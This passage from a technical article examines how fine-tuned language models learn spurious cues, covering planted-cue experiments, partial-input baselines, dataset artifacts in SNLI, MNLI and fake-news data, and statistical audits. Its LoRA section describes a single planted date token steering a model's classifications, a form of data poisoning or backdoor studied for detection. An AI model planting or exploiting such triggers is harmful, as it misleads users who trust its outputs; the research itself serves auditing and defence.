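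Most training examples don't contain the mark, so the model has to learn something else to classify them. But the mark has no counterexamples, so nothing corrects the model for giving it too much weight, as in the theory. Training only weakly reinforces such a rare cue at first, but evidently the cue can still dominate the model's predictions later, wherever it appears.

### Words, places and writing styles

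Zhou, Tang and colleagues (*Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, 2024) object that such planted cues are unrealistically explicit and easy to detect. They built a benchmark with subtler cues and fine-tuned BERT-base and three Llama models (text-generating models with 7 to 13 billion weights) on it.

For example, they used the word "honestly" as a cue in Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, which have ratings of one to five stars. They removed the word from the data, then inserted it into 0% of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star, 50% of the three-star, 75% of the four-star and 100% of the five-star. The normal test set has the same pattern. A second test set reverses it, so that all one-star reviews contain the word and no five-star reviews do.

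This cue is much weaker than the quotation mark. If the five ratings are equally common, 40% of the reviews that contain "honestly" have five stars, and 40% of those without it have one star. A rule based only on the word would therefore score 40% on the normal test set, where guessing gives 20%, and zero on the reversed set.

Other versions replace the single word with something less specific. One draws from 15 phrases such as "frankly speaking". Another adds a sentence saying where the reviewer wrote the review, more often a country for high ratings and a city for low ones. For the last two, Llama2-70B rewrote the reviews, in formal or casual English for one version and in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway for the other. These are BERT's results on Yelp.

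| Planted cue | Normal test set | Reversed test set |
|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| One of 15 similar phrases | 63.5% | 44.8% |
| A country or a city | 65.0% | 38.1% |
| Formal or casual language | 60.8% | 41.5% |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4% | 33.3% |

The cue lowers the score on the reversed test set but also raises it on the normal one, so only part of the gap between the columns is harm. A model that ignored the cue would probably score somewhere between the two.

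The place names are the most informative case because the training and test sets have no countries or cities in common. BERT must have learned a rule about countries and cities in general, rather than memorising that particular names go with a high rating. It could apply that rule to new names only because of what it had learned in pretraining. The theory left open whether pretraining makes cues, as well as core features, easier to learn, and in this case it clearly does.

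The results for writing style are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting may have changed the correct rating for some middling reviews. The "formal" and "casual" versions written by a language model may also differ in ways unrelated to formality, such as length or stock phrases.

On Go Emotions, a dataset of short comments reduced here to four emotional labels, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3% when the pattern for "honestly" was reversed. The word appears in no neutral comment in the training data but in every neutral comment in the reversed test set. A model that has learned to rule out "neutral" whenever the word appears will get all of these comments wrong. If neutral comments are the largest class, as they are in the original dataset, that accounts for much of the fall.

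Zhou and colleagues also weakened cues by multiplying all of a cue's probabilities by a factor λ. In most cases, the gap between the two test sets shrank as λ fell. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.8 doesn't change how well the presence of "honestly" predicts the rating, since 40% of the reviews that contain it still have five stars. But a fifth of the five-star reviews now lack the word, so its absence no longer rules out that rating. The word's average contribution to a five-star prediction fell from 1.58 to 0.53, according to SHAP, an attribution method that compares predictions with and without a given word. The model apparently relied less on the word overall, even though only its absence had become less informative.

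A third group of cues concerns topics. The model has to predict a beer's rating for palate, or how it feels in the mouth, and each palate review comes with an unrelated review of another beer's aroma or appearance. In one version, every training example pairs a palate review with an aroma review that has the same rating. BERT scored 91.2% on test pairs with matching ratings and 69.5% on pairs with conflicting ratings. Zhou and colleagues count the drop as a failure, but the training data had no conflicting pairs to show which rating was the task. BERT still followed palate on most of the conflicting test pairs, where a model that followed aroma alone would have scored zero.

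The Llama models usually lost less macro F1, the average of the F1 scores of all the classes, than BERT did. Llama3-8B lost only 0.01 on the 15 similar phrases in Yelp, where BERT lost 0.20. But all three Llama models lost between 0.31 and 0.37 on formal and casual language in Go Emotions. Larger models didn't always lose less, either. Llama2-13B lost 0.56 on "honestly" in Yelp, where BERT lost 0.31, although Llama2-13B's drop wasn't statistically significant, presumably because the runs varied so much. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may pick up subtle cues that a weaker one misses.

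### One token and a small number of trainable weights

Many people now fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + BA,

where B has only *r* columns and A only *r* rows. The number *r* is the rank. For a matrix of 768 × 768 weights, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 numbers, while LoRA with rank 1 adjusts 1,536.

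Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, tested whether a single planted token is enough to control a model fine-tuned with LoRA. They used IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, and inserted one date at a random place in every training review of one class. Then they added a date to all 25,000 test reviews. A model trained without planted dates assigned 14,003 of these reviews to class 0. The model trained with dates in class 0 assigned 24,686 to class 0, and the one trained with dates in class 1 assigned 24,488 to class 1.

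In this set-up, the presence or absence of the date identifies the class perfectly, so the model never needs to learn anything about films. In most of their other experiments, they mark only half of the examples in one class and use a different measure, the accuracy on a test set marked in the same way minus the accuracy on a clean test set. The table gives this gap in percentage points for a model with 22 million weights, when dates make up a tenth of each marked review.

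| Training steps | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| 5,000 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 30,000 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

At rank 1, longer training shrinks the gap by nearly three quarters, which is a large effect. Mateos Salles and colleagues still conclude that longer training doesn't help, because the gap never disappears.

The gap has a ceiling that makes it difficult to interpret. Only the marked reviews differ between the two test sets, and they are half of one of the two classes. If the model recognises a share *q* of that class without any marks, then

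gap ≤ ½ × ½ × (1 − *q*).

A gap of 20.1 points is possible only if *q* is below 20%, so after 500 steps at rank 1 the model correctly classified fewer than a fifth of the unmarked reviews in that class. It had learned to classify by the date, choosing the other class when there was none. After 30,000 steps, the gap of 5.3 points allows *q* to be as high as 79%, so the model may have learned much about the real task.

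Even with a small gap, though, the model may still rely on the date. A model that classified every clean review correctly and assigned every review with a date to the marked class would have a gap of zero, because in this test only reviews from that class have dates. Detecting this reliance requires adding dates to reviews from the other class, as in the experiment with 25,000 marked reviews.

The ceiling also explains a pattern in their results on CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test. The ceiling there is half of a fifth, or 10 points, and many of the gaps lie between 9 and 10.04. (Some probably exceed 10 because the marked share isn't exactly one half.) When the correct answer was in the marked position, models at the ceiling almost always chose it with a date and almost never without one.

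For the same small model, a higher rank gave a smaller gap when dates made up a tenth of the text but a larger gap when each review had a single date. In the single-date case, accuracy on the clean test set barely changed.

Mateos Salles (2026) proposes an explanation, without claiming to prove it, in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a thesis on the same experiments. The planted token shifts the model's vectors in roughly one direction, which even a rank-1 correction can represent. The real task needs several directions, so a higher rank helps with it. If the cue is strong but common, the model still needs the real task to explain the rest of the data, and extra rank lets it learn more of that task. This accounts for the smaller gaps under heavy marking. It works less well for a single token, because if rank 1 is enough to represent the cue, it isn't obvious why rank 64 should increase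 reliance on it.

A simpler explanation may be that models with fewer trainable parameters learn more slowly. In 500 steps, a rank-1 model might learn a strong cue but little else, and it might not learn a weak cue. The table is consistent with this, since the differences between ranks nearly vanish after 30,000 steps.

The reversal is also less general than it appears. In the thesis's results for a 335-million-weight model with a single token per review, the gap rose with rank for country names (from 0.7 to 3.0 points) and HTML tags (from 0.7 to 2.8), but fell for dates (from 4.2 to 3.6).

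**Model size.** Mateos Salles and colleagues say that larger models are no safer, citing a gap of 12.3 points for a Mistral model with 24 billion weights. In their main results on IMDB, however, the rank-1 gap fell from 20.1 points for the smallest model to 0.95 for Llama-3-8B. By the formula above, the Mistral model recognised at most 51% of the class without dates, which is so poor for a large model on film reviews that something else may have gone wrong in training. Llama's gap could be small even if the model relied completely on the date, so neither number shows whether larger models are safer.

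**Share of marked examples.** The thesis repeats the experiment with the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, by adding a patch to pictures in one of ten classes. When 75% of the class had the patch, the gap was at most 0.4 points at any rank. When the whole class had it, the gap was about 10 points, the maximum possible, so the encoder recognised almost no pictures of that class without the patch. Mateos Salles calls the encoder fairly robust at 75%, but it could equally have been following the patch, and the gap could not have revealed this. Still, the contrast shows that the unmarked quarter was enough to make the encoder learn the class itself.

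These effects also occur without LoRA. Du and colleagues trained all of DistilBERT, freezing the encoder only for the first epoch, and a single quotation mark controlled its predictions just as completely.

### Two features competing for the same label

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that when a cue and a core feature both predict the training labels, which one a model uses depends on how easily a classifier can extract each from the pretrained model's vectors and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contains against the cue. They measured ease of extraction by a probe's description length in bits, a measure similar to the one in Marty and colleagues' account. Models needed few counterexamples to use the core feature when it was easy to extract compared with the cue, and more when it was harder.

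However, a model doesn't necessarily use a feature just because it can extract it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the standard RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on tasks with two possible solutions. For example, the label might match both a grammatical feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains "the". They then tested the model on new sentences in which the two features disagreed, to see which one it had learned.

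Models could represent the grammatical features after fairly little pretraining, but needed far more before they used them over surface features. Only RoBERTa-base did so with any regularity. This fits the finding that BERT's vectors contain sentence structure even though BERT makes little use of it on HANS, and may be one reason RoBERTa scores higher there.

More recent experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small text-generating model, apply the same idea to many more features. Suppose that every passage in one class is computer code with Spanish text and every passage in the other is English prose. The labels don't show whether the task is to recognise code or Spanish. The researchers fine-tuned the model on datasets like this for 663 pairs of features, pairing their values both ways round, and tested it on the two missing combinations (here, Spanish prose and code with English text). In this example,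 the model classified the passages by language.

They then gave each feature a single number, its strength, chosen so that

*D* ≈ *s*₁ − *s*₂,

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the strengths of the two features. *D* is the average log-odds that the model gives to the answer implied by the first feature when the two disagree. If Spanish had a strength of 5 and code a strength of 2 (invented figures), *D* would be 3, which means odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, in favour of the answer that the language implies. The method is similar to chess ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' numbers. It predicted the winner in 92.4% of the pairs that the researchers had left out when they calculated the strengths.

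The language of a passage was one of the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and excessive agreement with the user were among the weakest. Features also tended to be stronger if their two values were further apart in the original model's vectors, but this relation was much weaker for fine-tuned models than for probes on frozen vectors. How easily a small classifier can extract a feature therefore only partly predicts whether fine-tuning will use it.

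A fixed strength for each cue can't fully explain the results, because the way the cues were paired sometimes affected which one the model learned. It learned mood when confident passages were happy and hesitant ones sad, but it learned confidence when the moods were swapped. These results are preliminary. Language models wrote nearly all of the passages and much of the code, and nobody reviewed the code in detail.

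Stating the task in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned model rely more on the intended feature. People ordinarily fine-tune BERT and RoBERTa without such an instruction, so the labels are the models' only information about the task.

### How planted cues differ from natural ones

Most planted cues are far more predictive than anything that occurs naturally in a dataset. Mateos Salles and colleagues measure this with conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label that remains after learning that a text contains a given word. For two equally common labels, it is 1 bit if the word carries no information about the label and 0 if the word determines it. A date planted in only one class has an entropy of 0. If 60% of the reviews containing a word are positive, the word has an entropy of 0.97 bits. In the unmodified IMDB and CommonsenseQA data, they found that most words appearing in at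 least 50 examples were close to the maximum.

Natural cues can be stronger when they involve more than one word. In McCoy and colleagues' count, 89% of the MNLI pairs with complete overlap are entailments, which leaves about 0.5 bits of uncertainty about whether such a pair is an entailment. But this cue has counterexamples, while the quotation mark and the dates have none when they are present. An experiment with a perfect cue can show that a model is capable of following a cue against all other evidence, but not how much the same model would rely on a cue that is wrong one time in ten.

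Planted cues are also irrelevant to the meaning of the text, which makes them easy to study but unlike most of the cues in MNLI. Deleting a random date from a film review leaves the opinion unchanged, so a good model should give the date no weight. But deleting "never" from a hypothesis usually changes its meaning and often changes the correct label. A good model should therefore give "never" some weight, and it is difficult to work out how much is too much.

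Zhou and colleagues' graded cues partly answer these objections. "Honestly" predicts a Yelp rating only loosely, yet reversing that relationship still lowered BERT's score by 27 points. However, their cues are still common. The word appears in about half of all reviews if the ratings are equally frequent, whereas complete word overlap occurs in 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs. A planted cue with that lower frequency and 89% reliability would be a much closer match. Testing the model on reversed examples every few hundred steps would then show whether a cue of realistic strength contributes to the fast rise in accuracy during the first epoch.

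## Finding cues in the training data

Unlike planted cues, the cues in an ordinary dataset are unknown, so researchers have to search for them. A good time to search is when a fine-tuned model reaches a very high score within a few hundred updates. Several kinds of audit need only the labelled examples and a simple classifier.

### Training on part of the input

The best known audit is the partial-input baseline, which Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Researchers keep one part of the input, delete the rest from every training and test example, train a new model from scratch on what remains, and test it on the reduced test set. In natural language inference, they usually keep the hypothesis. Nobody can tell whether "A man is asleep" follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the model should do no better than a rule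 that always gives the most common label.

Two papers tried this in 2018 and found that models did much better. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a classifier that sees only which words and word pairs occur in the hypothesis. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a bi-LSTM. The table gives their accuracy on MNLI and on SNLI, its predecessor, whose premises are image captions. (MNLI's mismatched test data comes from kinds of text that are absent from the training set.)

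| Dataset | Most common label | Words and word pairs | Bi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

These scores include lucky guesses. Suppose the word classifier could identify the correct label for a share *s* of the examples and gave the most common label for the rest. On SNLI, *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.343 = 0.67, so *s* is about 50%. On the matched MNLI data, *s* is about 29%.

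That puts a rough limit on what these cues can explain. BERT-base scores about 84% on MNLI, and the cues these two models used in the hypotheses would raise its accuracy only from 35% to about 55%. The rest of the rise could come from real inference or from a cue that involves both sentences, such as word overlap.

The limit is only rough because a partial-input score depends on the model. Feng and colleagues got 70.1% on SNLI hypotheses with BERT. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports only 61.6% with ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained encoder that scored 89.4% with both sentences. That is lower than the word classifier's score from 2018, so ELECTRA-Small evidently missed cues that a much simpler model had found. Román Jaimes proposes using the hypothesis-only score as the task's real baseline,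 in place of 33.3%. That is sensible, but the baseline should come from the best of several partial-input models.

Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets. It beat the most-common-label rule on six and gave the most common label every time on the other four. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the only two datasets for which people wrote hypotheses to match a label. But on SPR, which researchers generated automatically from existing annotations, the model scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for the most common label and 80.6% for the best published model with access to both sentences. One SPR hypothesis is that a judge was aware of a dismissal. General knowledge about judges probably helps a lot in labelling it, and Poliak and colleagues accept that using knowledge of the world may be legitimate, so a high partial-input score isn't always a sign of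 careless writing.

### The writers' habits

The crowdworkers for SNLI, like those for MNLI, wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. Doing this thousands of times encourages workers to reuse simple strategies. The easiest way to contradict a premise is to negate it or describe an incompatible activity, so "nobody" and "sleeping" became signs of contradiction. "Cat" did too, probably because many SNLI captions describe dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For the neutral label, they added a plausible detail that the premise doesn't settle, often a purpose or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad".

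Annotators may have learned some of these strategies from the instructions. The SNLI guidelines gave the example of two dogs running through a field, with a true hypothesis that mentioned animals outdoors and a neutral one about puppies running to catch a stick. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly associated with entailment in the finished dataset.

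Besides single words, the length of a hypothesis can be a cue to its label. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five words or fewer are entailments. Some workers apparently wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. The premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

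Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test sets into "easy" examples, which their word classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three inference models they retrained scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They conclude that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The gap is consistent with that, but the hard part probably also contains more mislabelled and unclear pairs. The word classifier scores zero on the hard part by construction, so a model that gets 72.7% of it right must be using much more than that classifier's cues.

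### The argument-comprehension case

Partial-input baselines led to a more drastic conclusion about a smaller dataset, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each example has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to a conclusion. The model has to choose the warrant that supports the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The other warrant, that all other search engines redirect to Google, would support the opposite claim.

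In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large on the 1,210 training examples. The best of 20 runs scored 77.0%, close to the 79.8% average of people without training in the task. That score overstates how well BERT usually did, since the median was 71.2% and five runs failed to train. The result surprised them because the task seems to need knowledge about search engines and monopolies that the examples don't supply.

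They noticed the word "not" in the warrants of examples that were easy for BERT. They describe such a cue by its coverage, the share of examples in which the word occurs in exactly one of the two warrants, and its productivity, the share of those examples in which that warrant is correct. Over the whole dataset, "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%.

But "not" alone can't account for the test score. On the test set, its productivity was only 52% and its coverage was 77%. A rule that chose the warrant with "not" when only one had it, and guessed otherwise, would score 0.77 × 0.52 + 0.23 × 0.5, or 51.5%. Niven and Kao found other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and phrases such as "will not". They also report that BERT depended less on the strongest cue word than simpler models did, so it had probably learned combinations of weaker cues.

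A partial-input test measures the combined effect of all such cues. When BERT saw only the two warrants, with no claim or reason, its best run scored 71.2%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains together to account for the whole 77%. This sum is shaky because it relies on the best of many variable runs, and the average scores fell when they added the reason or the claim. Still, a model that hasn't seen the claim or the reason shouldn't score anywhere near 71%.

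Their second test is more convincing. They copied every example and negated the claim in the copy, which made the other warrant correct. Each pair of warrants therefore appears twice with opposite answers, so a model that uses only the warrants will give the same answer both times and get exactly one right. They trained BERT on the original data and tested it on this balanced set, where it averaged 50.4% and scored 53.3% in its best run.

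Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This fairly describes BERT after fine-tuning on these 1,210 examples, but it doesn't show that BERT couldn't learn the task from better data, since the original examples did little to train it to use anything beyond the warrants.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, had already reported an experiment with similar mirrored examples in the training set. Its neural models then did no better than guessing. The paper took this as a sign that the task could not be solved from words and phrases alone. In hindsight, the mirrored examples more likely removed the cues the models needed.

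### A news classifier that can do without the news

Datasets built for practical use also contain such cues. ISOT is a widely used collection of 23,481 fake and 21,417 real news articles from 2015 to 2018. All the real articles come from the Reuters website, while the fake ones come from various sites that fact-checkers had flagged. *FakeSwarm* (2023) reports that texts beginning with "Reuters" were always real, and removes the source information before training.

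Leaks also remained in the articles' metadata. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of the dataset, a classifier trained on the metadata alone reached an F1 score of 1.000. The subject labels may be the reason. *FakeSwarm* treated them as harmless on the assumption that real and fake news shared the same categories, but the category names it lists don't overlap. Fake articles have subjects such as "Politics" and "Middle-East", while real ones have "Politics News" or "World News".

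Deleting the obvious tags doesn't solve the problem. After the audit removed the leaks it had identified, the remaining signal was spread over many features instead of a few telltale words. This is expected when one class comes entirely from Reuters, because anything typical of its house style will predict the label. A fine-tuned DistilBERT did better than a simpler model on articles from the same source, but when the topics changed, it lost about 2.5 times as much average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones). All three models in the audit ranked examples from LIAR, another fact-checking dataset, at close to chance. LIAR consists of short political statements, so some of that failure may come from the change of format.

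An audit of a suspiciously good score should therefore begin with whatever surrounds the text, such as source names, category labels, dates and formatting. Another check that takes little compute is to train a weak model on the full input. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) did this for a dataset of 39,757 source code snippets used to detect security vulnerabilities. A linear classifier that used only three-token sequences outperformed VulDeePecker, a neural detector 18 times its size. The paper concludes that VulDeePecker relies on artifacts of the dataset.

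More recent vulnerability detectors show similar symptoms, but the cause is less certain. In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), the detector LineVul was trained on BigVul and had an F1 score of 91.0% on that dataset, but between 0% and 13.1% on three others. Differences between the datasets in labelling and in the share of vulnerable code could explain part of the drop. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) adds more direct evidence. Models trained on BigVul had high F1 scores, but most of their correct warnings were due to lines of code that weren't vulnerable.

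### Measuring the association between words and labels

A partial-input baseline shows that cues exist but doesn't identify them. Researchers find them by counting how often each word or phrase occurs with each label. Ranking the results is the hard part, because very common words and rare words that occur with one label by chance can both rank highest.

The odds ratio divides the odds of a label when the word is present by the odds when it is absent. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never" and contradiction in MNLI. With three equally common labels, this means that just under 60% of the pairs with "never" are contradictions. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the LMI score that Du and colleagues used, without its frequency factor:

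PMI(*w*, *y*) = log( *p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*) ).

Neither measure accounts for how much data there is. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to all counts before calculating PMI, which keeps rare words from reaching the top of the list.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a significance test instead. If a word occurs *n* times and a share *p̂* of those occurrences have a given label, then

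z = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *p*₀ is the share expected if the word has no association with the label, or 1/3 for SNLI. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation.

In Román Jaimes's counts for SNLI, the phrase "is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, and 86% of those occurrences are in contradictions. The denominator of z is √(0.2222/3,737) = 0.0077, so z = (0.86 − 0.333)/0.0077, or about 68. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000. That raises the threshold for z to about 5, and "is sleeping" is far above it.

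The table compares the measures for four phrases. The odds ratios, PMI and z are calculated from Román Jaimes's rounded shares, with each occurrence counted as a separate pair.

| Phrase | Occurrences | In contradictions | Odds ratio | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% | 12 | 0.95 | 68 |
| in the | 33,127 | 42% | 1.5 | 0.23 | 33 |
| nobody has | 340 | 100% | infinite | 1.10 | 26 |
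| man is | 56,721 | 36% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 13 |

All four pass the test, including "man is", which is nearly useless for predicting the label. A word that occurs 100 times has to appear with one label about 57% of the time to reach the threshold, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%. The z-score measures how certain it is that an association exists, and a large dataset makes even trivial associations certain. The z-score also assumes that examples are independent, but the same crowdworker may have written hundreds of hypotheses, so the real evidence is somewhat weaker than the z-score indicates.

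LMI also ranks common words too high, and puts "in the" first among these cues for contradiction. Román Jaimes replaces the word's frequency in the formula with its logarithm. "Nobody is" then comes first, and every phrase in the top 15 has at least 83% of its occurrences in contradictions. This list is more useful than a ranking by z for choosing which cues to investigate. Ravuru and Srivastava require the association to pass a significance test, meet a minimum odds ratio, and hold in a second part of the data.

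### Is every correlated word suspect?

Gardner and colleagues flag even weak associations because, in their view, no single word should give any information about the label in a true test of language understanding. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. They argue that context can always reverse a word's contribution. For example, "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, since the review might be sarcastic or say "not amazing".

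They also show how small human biases produce cues. Imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased source with two labels. Whenever a certain word appears with label 0, the writer discards the example with probability *r* and draws again. For every example that pairs the word with label 1, only 1 − *r* examples pair it with label 0, so the share with label 1 is

*p*(*y* = 1 | word) = 1/(2 − *r*).

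The share is 67% with *r* = 0.5 and 52.6% with *r* = 0.1. Collecting more data from the same writers leaves these shares unchanged and only makes the bias easier to detect. At *r* = 0.1, the word would reach a z of 5 after about 9,000 occurrences.

Some evidence suggests that models pick up these weaker associations too. Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, on SNLI and then gave it single words as input. On average, the model's predicted probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the result may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

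They also repeated the z-test on the SNLI examples that dataset cartography classes as ambiguous. Far fewer words were associated with a label in these examples than in a random sample of the same size. This somewhat supports the idea that easy-to-learn examples contain disproportionately many cues.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the competency condition puts very different correlations in one category. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" are correlated with a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the label the same, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it. The correlation with "pizza" could easily reverse among reviewers who dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers who usually use "amazing" as a criticism.

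He works this out for a toy language in which every review has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. If 10% of both positive and negative reviews use negation, a positive adjective occurs in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. The z-test would flag the adjective, even though its association with the label comes from its meaning. Neither the verb nor the adjective would predict the label on its own if exactly half of the reviews in each class contained a negation, with "wasn't disappointing" as common as "was delicious". The label would then depend only on the combination of negation and adjective, as in the XOR problem, but real language is almost never balanced like this.

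The condition can also fail in the other direction. In the balanced toy language, no word is correlated with the label, but changing a single adjective still flips the label. Eisenstein concludes that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a cue to be spurious, and that identifying a spurious cue takes knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) also states that features that affect the label are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones.

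The two sides partly have different goals in mind. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps classify reviews accurately, and object only to treating its use as evidence that a machine understands language. Eisenstein's position is more practical for an audit. The statistics produce a list of candidate cues, and a person then has to judge whether changing each one should change the label.

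### Low scores and high scores

A dataset can contain cues even if a partial-input model fails on it. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with a modified SNLI, in which they add one of three code words to the premise and one of three to the hypothesis. Each label corresponds to three of the nine combinations. Neither code word alone gives any information about the label, so the code words don't help a model that sees only one sentence, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

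They found a milder case in the real SNLI. Adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised BERT's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. For example, the noun "camera" helped the model classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, presumably because children in photographs with cameras are usually smiling. Word overlap, which misled BERT on HANS, is a more important example of a cue that a hypothesis-only model misses. No hypothesis-only audit of MNLI could have found it, because it depends on both sentences.

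The choice of model also matters. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a new inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21% to 29%, below a chance level of 33.3%, and concludes that simple artifacts aren't a problem. But the test used two large instruction-following models. If they weren't trained on the dataset's hypotheses, they couldn't have learned its writers' habits. A low score would then show only that the models couldn't guess the answer, not that the dataset is free of cues.

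A high partial-input score is also easy to over-interpret, because it comes from a model trained only on partial input. A model trained on the full input may not rely on the same cues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa-base, which scored about 70% on SNLI with partial input and 91% with both sentences. They chose 300 examples that were likely to contain cues, because either the partial-input model or a simple word-based model had classified them correctly. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis as it was.

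The full-input RoBERTa got about 73% of the edited examples right. A model that followed only the hypothesis would have kept giving the old answers, so RoBERTa was clearly using the premise. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", meaning that a high score shows a model might be ignoring the premise but doesn't prove that it is. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested more models on ten datasets and found that whether a model ignores part of its input depends mainly on the dataset.

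## Testing whether a trained model uses a cue

Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises and checked RoBERTa's new answers. This tests the trained model directly, which an audit of the data can't do. Such tests differ a lot in how much they prove. Checking a model's confidence is easy but proves very little. Attributions suggest which words matter, and challenge sets can expose a pattern of errors. Editing a cue out of real examples comes closest to showing that the cue causes the model's answers.

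### Confidence

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy. When it gives its answers a probability of 0.8, for example, about 80% of them should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *n* is the total.

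A model that relies entirely on a shortcut can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Suppose it uses only a cue that agrees with the label in 900 of 1,000 test examples, and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9. All predictions fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.9, so the ECE is zero. On the 100 examples where the cue disagrees with the label, accuracy is zero and the ECE is 0.9.

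In *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), Bihani and Rayz compared shortcut use and calibration in five pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight datasets. Following Du and colleagues, they counted a prediction as a shortcut when words with high attributions were also strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, 97.2% of BERT's predictions met this criterion, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.01. Bihani and Rayz report that better calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts.

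Their results only partly support this general claim. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they need, BERT had the highest share of shortcut predictions of the five models (97.4%) but by far the worst ECE (0.39). The criterion also lacks a chance baseline, as it did in Du and colleagues' work, and it counts words that a good classifier should use, such as "awesome" in a positive review. The invented example above therefore better supports their main point, that good calibration doesn't rule out a shortcut.

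### Attributions

Both of these studies calculate attributions with integrated gradients. Taking the gradient at the real input would be simpler, but when the model is confident, even a decisive word could seem unimportant. That gradient measures how much the output changes with a small change in each word's vector, and a confident model's output hardly changes. With two labels, the gradient of the probability *p* with respect to the model's score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99.

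Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over *m* equal steps from an empty baseline *b* to the real input *x*. For an output *F* and input number *i*, this gives

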